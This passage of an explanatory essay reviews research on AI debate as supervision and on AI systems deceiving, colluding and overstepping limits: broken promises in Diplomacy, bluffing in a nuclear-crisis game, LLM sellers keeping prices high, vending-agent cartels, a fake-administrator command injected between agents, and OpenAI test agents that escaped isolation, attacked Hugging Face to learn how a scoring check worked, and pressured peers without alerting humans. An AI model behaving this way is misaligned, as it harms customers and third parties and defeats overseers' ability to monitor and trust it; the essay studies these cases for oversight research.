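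The team tested whether such mixes exist. They wrote a prompt to stand in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, then had an AI reword the prompt 100 times to create imperfect copies. The best mix of the copies matched the original much better than the best single copy. They found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. This supports the idea that scattered errors can average out. It doesn't show that the errors of commercial AI systems are scattered, and if those systems all tried to hold the user's attention, that would push them in the same direction.

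### Two AI systems before one judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Later experiments usually compare two debaters with a single adviser, who argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

The early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. A lone human adviser who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With AI, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one adviser, so debate brought no gain. The AI debaters quoted much less evidence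 than the human debaters and often repeated themselves.

In 2024 experiments, debates between stronger models could help weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. Judges again did better with a debate than with a single adviser. When a single adviser disagreed with judges who held mainstream scientific views, the judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

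The newest experiment is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and picked 507 human judges so that about half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about a detail of the subject, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

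Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while those who heard a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it finished only about 9 points ahead, even though the difference in gains was about 19 points. Its final score was also not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The experiment is good evidence that hearing both sides can correct false beliefs, but poor evidence that a single person could safely supervise AI systems in this way.

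Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges read a debate and voted, with more weight given to those who were more confident. Letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. The more confident judges were also right more often, so a supervisor could act on confident verdicts and check the rest another way.

AI judges did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 false beliefs in advance, debate made it slightly more likely to keep them.

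The researchers also formed panels of seven AI judges that discussed each case after the debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer less often (11.1%) and a wrong one more often (27.8%). Someone who asks several AI assistants to judge an argument therefore has good reason to use different models.

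### When rivalry stops protecting the listener

All the helpful results require that the same person hears both sides. Suppose two parties each have an AI that moves its listeners 9 points toward its side, and each AI talks to a different half of the voters, so nobody hears both. If everyone starts at 50, one half ends up at 59 and the other at 41. The average is still 50, so the competition looks balanced, but the two halves now disagree by 18 points.

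Competition for customers might still help people who use only one assistant. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models AI systems that talk to each user privately, and finds that competition can force them to disclose all the information they have to win the user. But the user has to be able to compare the systems, and someone whose assistant has her calendar, messages and years of private conversations probably won't test a competitor very often.

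Hearing both sides may also help less if both use AI from the same developer. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when rival campaigns rent equally good AI, its developer can tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for. The developer would then influence both campaigns without having to persuade any voters itself.

The protection also fails when listeners cannot check what they hear. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was barely related to whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were also about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. At ten minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would take more than six hours. Marta could ask Birch to check Alder's claims, but then she would need a way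 to check Birch's answers.

Debate experiments don't show part of this problem because both sides get the same number of words. Outside an experiment, a system that made three times as many claims as its opponent could leave the opponent no time to answer most of them. Fair rules for length and speed may therefore protect listeners as much as an opponent does.

Such rules might not be enough if the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four kinds of supervision. Debate did best of the four when the gap in ability was the same, but all of them failed more often as the supervised system became stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are beyond the judge's understanding. It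 proposes that the AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement, on the theory that following the truth is the most efficient way to do so. But agreeing on a falsehood could be just as efficient if both systems gained from it.

Flattery is probably the best current example of an interest that competing AI systems share. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again, so competition for such users would reward flattery.

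The taste for dependence in the washing-machine example may also be realistic. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies at the UK's AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Their choices in the market would reward the companion they kept returning to, even if they would have been happier without it.

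AI systems with a common goal could also pretend to disagree. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan, in which one AI tried to persuade them to do something while a second AI raised objections. People tended to follow when the second AI came to agree with the first. The objections made the exchange look like a real debate, but the researchers had scripted both roles. Someone who treats disagreement between AI systems as a sign of honesty would be especially easy to fool. To know whether the systems were really opposed, she would have to find out who controls each one and what each stands to gain.

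## Experiments in which AI systems deceive and collude with each other

Researchers have had AI systems play strategy games, run competing shops and buy from one another. The systems often broke promises, and in several experiments they kept prices high at their customers' expense. The significance of this behavior depends heavily on the systems' instructions. A model that betrays an ally in a game built around betrayal may only be playing well. It is more worrying when two models keep prices high even though their instructions mention only profit.

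### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of early twentieth-century Europe. They negotiate before each round of moves, then their orders all take effect at the same time. Players need allies to advance, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, which combined a language model with a planning program and could beat human experts at the board game Diplomacy. Meta trained it on a "truthful" part of its data and claimed that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, examined CICERO's games and disputed this claim. In one case CICERO made a commitment it never intended to keep, and in another it attacked Russia in breach of an agreement. It finished that competition with more than twice as many territories as the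 runner-up. But *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that credits CICERO's success mainly to better strategy, so its lies may have gained it little.

CICERO's makers trained it specifically to play Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play without such training. To measure honesty, they had four models each play France in eight games with minimal instructions. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. Failing to act counted as breaking a promise.

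| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models make promises they can easily keep and break those that would limit them most. Incompetence could explain much of this pattern. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders went wrong especially often. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must write a correct and specific order. Broken promises not to attack are therefore better evidence of betrayal, since a model has to send its units against an ally to break one. Even these figures are rough, because three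 GPT-4o judges agreed only moderately well when the researchers compared them on 50 messages.

Friendly relations also seemed to restrain some models. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army. When the researchers banned all messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their scoring scale. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that o3 held back from taking its allies' territory.

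The instructions strongly affected how aggressively models played. Under the plainest instructions, Mistral-Small ordered about 59% of its units to hold still. After the researchers told it that holding still meant losing and that its units were conquerors, the share fell to 24%. With similar wording, Devstral-Small, another small model, went from winning three in ten games as France to winning nine in ten.

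### Signals and strikes in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne measured deception by comparing the announcements with the actions.

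Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini on 50%. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once it reached the nuclear part of the list, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of earlier turns but did not adapt.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four games without one, usually because it held back while its opponent advanced, but won six of the eight games with one. In one of these games, it behaved with restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced an escalation but took a much milder action. On turn 19 it chose a large nuclear campaign when Gemini expected a conventional attack. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, although GPT-5.2's announcement on turn 19 was accurate. Payne had built random accidents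 into the game to imitate the confusion of war, and one of them then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

The game's design encouraged much of this behaviour. Its rules let models announce one action and take another, and its instructions told them to judge each other's credibility. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, and in one scenario a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the deception spontaneous, which is true in the sense that no instruction told a model when to deceive, but the designer had given the models that option. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the others, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

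In the whole tournament, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Threats rarely worked. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. This suggests that AI systems may not reach the bargains that Fearon's theory would lead us to expect. But every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a model gained little by settling for half. A better test would let both sides score well from a settlement.

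### How two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Collusion between sellers needs no lies, or even messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a simulated market that shows why. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

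units in each period. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing. The formula means that a cheaper product sells more, but some customers stay with the dearer one because they like it better.

The competitive price in this market is about 1.47. If both firms charge it, neither can gain by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. If the first firm charges 1.47 and the second charges 1.92, the first sells 77.8 units at a profit of 0.47 each and earns 36.6. The second sells 12.86 units at a profit of 0.92 each and earns 11.8. The table gives the profits for all four combinations, with the first firm's profit listed first.

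| | Second firm charges 1.47 | Second firm charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| First firm charges 1.47 | 22.3, 22.3 | 36.6, 11.8 |
| First firm charges 1.92 | 11.8, 36.6 | 33.8, 33.8 |

If the firms meet only once, each earns more at the low price whatever the other does. Both therefore charge 1.47 and earn 22.3, although they could have earned 33.8. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here customers would pay for the firms' gain from cooperating.

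If the firms compete repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each charges 1.92 until the other charges less, and 1.47 forever after. A firm that undercuts by charging 1.47 gains 2.8 in the first period and loses 11.5 in every later one. Over ten periods it earns about 237, compared with 338 if it had kept its price high. Cutting its price only to 1.66 would earn it about 41.0 in the first period, a gain of 7.2, but a single later period of low prices would cost it more than that.

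How much the firms care about the future also matters. If a firm gives each period δ times the weight of the one before, it keeps its price high as long as

7.2 ≤ 11.5 × δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least about 0.39. A firm therefore doesn't have to be very patient. It only has to expect that the other will notice a cut and respond. Neither firm has proposed anything to the other, so an investigator who searched their messages for a cartel would find nothing.

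Collusion is weaker when both firms know which period will be the last. Neither firm can punish the other for cutting its price in that period, so both cut. They then have no reason to keep prices high in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price in runs of 300 periods. Each copy received recent prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for its next turn. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer, and the two copies could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

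The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the seller should not undermine its profits. In the other, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could earn, and with the second, the average final price was about 1.69. A seller could therefore raise prices for the public by choosing an apparently harmless sentence for its instructions. Adding an instruction to prefer early profits to later ones hardly changed the price, although theory predicts that impatient sellers collude less.

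To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues read the notes. Of the 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. They then rewound the runs to an earlier period and replaced a seller's notes with a warning about price wars. This raised the seller's next price by an average of 0.039, while notes recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Because the researchers changed only the notes, this is good evidence that such thoughts affect prices and are not just an explanation the model makes up afterwards.

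The sellers' actual retaliation was surprisingly mild. With the more profitable wording, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next period, rising to about 0.02 if the first cut lasted. At that rate, a seller that lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn about 39 a period instead of 33.8, while its rival's price would fall only to about 1.87. Large cuts may have met a harsher response than these averages suggest. But when the researchers set the two wordings against each other, the seller whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. The high prices therefore seem to have depended more on the fear of a price war than on any real danger of one. If so, they might not last against a competitor that cut its price to test the threat.

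The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the more profitable wording. Over 21 runs, the final price averaged 1.79 and profit averaged 27.2. They had also found similar behaviour in auctions, where two bidders who valued an item equally sometimes bid well below its value to them and so paid the seller less. Bidders colluded when their instructions mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits, but not when they mentioned that higher bids win more auctions.

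When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no and explained that doing so was illegal. Several honest shopkeepers could each ask the same question, get this answer, and still end up overcharging their customers. Researchers have begun to look for remedies, for example in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which starts from the same experiment.

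### Cartels among vending machines

AI sellers that can talk to each other can also make explicit agreements. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In the solo version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages stock, prices and suppliers. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. The score is the money left at the end, and the profile *Andon Labs* quotes a prompt that also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

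Anthropic's models have a mixed record in these tests. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, as Futurism reported. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, that GPT-5.5 then beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and still joined cartels, though less often. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by it.

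The next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to the earlier behaviour. It competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to start price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also lied to a supplier about a competing quote, and in another case it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* gives the same figures. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

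NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. This could work because a seller that reliably matches its competitors' prices removes their reason to undercut it, so it can get most of the benefit of a cartel without joining one.

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a contest between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the agents knew they were competing against AI systems but not which models, because the competitors had human pseudonyms. The final balances are from TechFeed, and the numbers of broken truces are from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

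| Model | Final balance | Truces broken, all six runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

These counts don't show which model was least trustworthy, because a model that agrees to more truces has more to break. Opus 5 noted at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed that the sellers set minimum prices or divide the products between them.

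In a July 2026 post, the blogger Manton Reece quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol broke a price agreement that it had proposed itself. All the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). If customers always choose the cheapest bottle, a price one cent lower is enough to win every sale.

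Deception and collusion worked against each other here. A cartel needs its members to keep their word, so sellers that cheat each other may accidentally protect their customers. But customers can't count on this, because models that got better at keeping agreements with each other would also get better at overcharging. Developers who train a model to be honest with everyone might therefore make its cartels more stable, unless they also train it not to join any.

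### When one AI system influences another

Duffy and colleagues also used Diplomacy to test whether one model could win over others that distrusted it. Mistral-Small played every power except Turkey, and all of these powers started out considering Turkey an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve its relations with them by a prescribed method, such as reasoned argument, an apology or a lie. They ran 20 trials of each method with several different models playing Turkey. A trial succeeded if another power stopped treating Turkey as an enemy.

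Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lies and apologies both worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness or empathy, which had little effect. The persuaders could also put a fake administrator's command in a message, telling the recipient to obey. These commands succeeded 31% of the time and shifted attitudes more than twice as far as the best other method.

The fake command works like the line in a shared document that Birch might mistake for its operator's order. However, Duffy and colleagues tested only one target, a small model that hadn't been told to resist such attempts. Larger models may resist better, and developers can train models against tricks they know about.

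An AI seller may not need to deceive an AI buyer if it can make the first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. All the shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time without waiting for another. GPT-4.1 varied its choices the most, but in one test it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13% of the time.

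A business could exploit this by replying within a second with an honest offer that is worse than the next one would have been. Its competitors would then do better to spend money on speed than on quality. A shopping agent that stops after one offer also loses the protection that Marta had from hearing both Alder and Birch. The owner could probably correct this fault easily by requiring the agent to collect three offers before it chooses.

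People also worry that AI systems will protect each other because they are alike. These experiments give that idea little support. The vending agents knew that their competitors were AI systems and cheated them anyway. The sellers in the pricing experiment kept prices high without knowing that their competitor was an AI system, so they can't have done it to help another AI. In Payne's game, even copies of the same model did not become allies. When Claude played a copy of itself, the first use of nuclear weapons came on turn 4 and one side had won by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats. Each model played only one such game, so the contrast could be partly luck. None of these experiments gave a model the chance to save another to its own detriment, which would be a more direct test.

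### Which results survive the objections

Games can reward lying. Diplomacy gives players good reasons to betray allies, and Payne's game gives them good reasons to bluff, so the rates of broken promises in these games are little evidence of how often models would lie elsewhere. Differences between models playing the same game are more informative. Kimi-K2 broke its non-aggression promises more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same rules, so something about the models themselves must matter too. Rewards for lying can't explain the pricing results, because the sellers had no way to lie to each other. They explain why Turkey would send the fake command, but not why anyone would obey it.

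A related objection is that people assigned the models their goals. They did in every experiment here, so we can't infer from a vending-machine cartel that AI systems want money or power for themselves. The threat of shutdown in the Arena and the leaders' profiles in Payne's game also supplied motives that a more ordinary assignment would not. The objection is weaker against the pricing result, because any shop would give its pricing software the goal of making a profit. The researchers gave the models that goal but didn't tell them how to reach it, and the models arrived at high prices under three different wordings.

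Models can also pursue a goal without using bad means. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, even though its task was to make as much money as possible. Developers therefore seem able to reduce such behaviour, though Fable 5's worse results suggest that the improvement can disappear in the next model. If honest models earn less, as Opus 4.8 did, the selection that Hendrycks describes would favour dishonest ones.

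Models may also recognise that they are in a test. This is a serious problem for the vending experiments, because Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that the models knew they were in a simulation. A model might cheat because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, so we don't know whether the results overstate or understate how much models would cheat in reality. Fable 5 evidently did not think the setting excused price fixing, since it wrote that the practice was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" before taking part in it under the name of market stabilisation. But one remark can't show how it would act with real customers, and Andon's co-founder doubts that models reliably distinguish simulations from reality.

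This objection applies less to the pricing experiment, because its instructions describe an ordinary user who needs help with a price. Fish and colleagues also cite field studies of older pricing software, including one of German petrol stations, as support for the general concern. That software did not use language models, but it set prices for real customers. Several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace recently started using generative AI for pricing, so researchers may soon be able to study the newer systems in the same way.

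The last objection is that two copies of one model are not independent rivals. Both sellers in the main pricing experiment were GPT-4, often with identical instructions. If one copy picks a price of 1.80, the other probably will too, and prices may stay high although neither is responding to the other. Giving the sellers differently worded instructions does not fully answer this objection, since both still use the same model. Fish and colleagues later found that models from Anthropic and Google also tended to charge high prices, though to varying degrees. The Arena provides more direct evidence, because models from three different companies agreed on a minimum price there, although the agreement did not last. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines the same question in markets where the sellers use different language models.

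For customers, however, it may not matter much whether similar thinking or retaliation keeps prices up. Thousands of competing shops could rent the same model, and some might copy the same popular instructions. Their prices could then rise together without any agreement between them. A competition authority might do better to test the model itself in a simulated market before shops use it, and again whenever its developer releases a new version.

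## What AI agents have done outside planned experiments

In Germany, competing petrol stations earned more per litre after they let software set their prices. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack another company. That same month, an agent running on an Anthropic model invented several people to put pressure on a programmer. These cases affected people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, but none is a full example of rival AI systems manipulating people against each other. The petrol stations' programs were rivals but deceived nobody, OpenAI's agents were on the same side, and the agent that invented people had no competitor.

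### Petrol prices in Germany

Fish and colleagues cite the German study, a 2020 working paper by Stephanie Assad and three other economists titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, in support of their pricing experiments. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017, but no public list showed which stations used it. The economists therefore looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to competitors.

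Stations that buy software may differ from their neighbours in other ways. For example, a new manager might both buy the software and renovate the shop. To reduce this problem, the economists relied on decisions by each brand's headquarters, which affect many stations at once and have little to do with conditions in any one neighbourhood.

Stations with competitors nearby increased their margins by about 9% after adopting the software, while stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. If a station normally keeps 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds about 2 cents, or a little over a euro on a 50-litre tank.

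If the software only helped stations understand their customers, a station without competitors should also have gained. Since it did not, the software seems to have weakened competition. Margins also took about a year to rise, which would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other. But the economists inferred which stations used the software and could not examine it, so they could not show how it kept prices up.

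Each program served a different owner, and the owners competed for the same drivers, yet the programs' behaviour helped both owners at the drivers' expense. These programs could only set prices. They could not talk to drivers or message each other, as today's AI agents can.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, grew out of a test at OpenAI. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI agents can break into computer programs. Each agent gets one program and one weakness it is allowed to use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet.

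Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On 8 July, an agent that was stuck on its task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software, and it asked them for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

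OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them, or 58%, joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The 1,200 were at most about 6% of all the agents OpenAI had launched, so these figures describe only agents that found the board.

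The agents got in with the help of login details that people had accidentally left public. They reached Hugging Face's working servers and copied four private collections of code. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July. On 27 June, its staff had noticed agents using a similar board but decided there was no need to stop the test.

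### What the agents wanted

The agents worked out the secret answers to their tasks within hours of the board's creation. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. They set out to fool this program, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone.

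METR had an AI model look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
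| A way to reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI gives a simpler account, in which the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have wanted both solutions and information about the scoring program. In METR's classification, the main motive was to get information about the scoring program for about 60% of the agents, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

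These numbers are rough. METR did not have time to check the classification carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced it, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so it may have described their motives as more innocent than they were.

### How agents recruited and refused each other

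One agent with a large budget of computing time became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and persuaded them to volunteer. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another told it that its score was already lost, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should keep its promise. The reluctant agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness to the others required it to go ahead.

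The agent applying the pressure probably believed what it said, although its behavior looks like manipulation. The agents thought anyone who had seen a stolen answer could no longer pass. The check they feared did not exist, so the volunteers were giving up chances they still had. Agents that share a false belief can evidently talk each other into harmful mistakes without any of them lying.

A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its attempt minutes before finishing its task, after calculating that the attempt would help the others very little. Another agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. A third took part in the attack but refused to delete or restart the company's machines.

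In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent complied. Such scruples rarely had much effect, though. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

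None of the agents alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some of them thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. This is discouraging for Brin's idea of using AI systems as watchdogs, although these agents had no rivals and no reward or obvious channel for reporting.

### Self-interest or training

The blogger Sean Goedecke thinks the agents cooperated out of self-interest. He cites a note in which one agent wrote "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit", then reasoned that the group might find a general method if somebody had more time. He thinks the agent helped because it expected the group's success to improve its own chances. He concludes that language models do not by default treat other copies' tasks as their own.

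Goedecke expects self-interested agents to fall into the same races to the bottom as people, however intelligent they become. He sees two ways to avoid this. There could be only one very powerful agent, or all the copies of a model could consider themselves a single being and be unable to imagine having separate goals. He doubts that AI companies are heading towards either, and says they are building something like the Greek pantheon, whose members are superhuman but fallible and have their own interests. He adds that copies with a shared identity would be vulnerable to an impostor, who could pose as one of them and tell the others what they already believe.

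Several of the notes that METR collected do not fit his reading. One agent arranged for information to reach the board after its own run had ended, when it could no longer benefit, and called this altruistic. METR also found very few explicit exchanges of favours, and did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But the agents that volunteered often believed that their own tasks were hopeless, so they may have thought they were giving up little.

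The agents' training probably explains more of their behavior than either self-interest or altruism. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes that nobody had planned for, including a request for a missing file. OpenAI found that training then reinforced this improvised cooperation, and that the more serious cases became much more common during one training run. An agent that has earned rewards by working with others may keep doing so regardless of whose interests that serves.

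The incident is good evidence that AI agents can collude, since they cooperated against the wishes of the company running them and at the expense of Hugging Face. It is weak evidence about how rival agents would behave. About 95% of the participating agents ran on one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the others ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own task, and no agent's success lowered another's score. A better test would give agents from several companies tasks at which they could not all succeed.

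The agents also cooperated more easily because they were alike. They understood very short messages that would have confused an outsider, and METR suggests that similar models working on similar tasks already shared the necessary context. This supports the argument that AI systems could coordinate more easily with each other than with people, at least when they are copies of one model.

Even copies had trouble knowing who they were dealing with. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. The agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and the group sent 429 signed messages that day. Agamemnon had no such check when a dream came to him looking like Nestor. But signatures only help if the recipient verifies them, and METR found an agent that seems to have trusted a signed message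 without verifying it.

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards included in the versions its customers use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that surround its commercial models made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. METR's report did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it does not independently confirm this figure.

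### An agent that invented people

OpenAI's agents rarely tried to deceive people, apart from giving some harmful files harmless descriptions. An agent tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went much further. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times on seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

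Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts may be weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they appear, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of a single chain of events that one agent started, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

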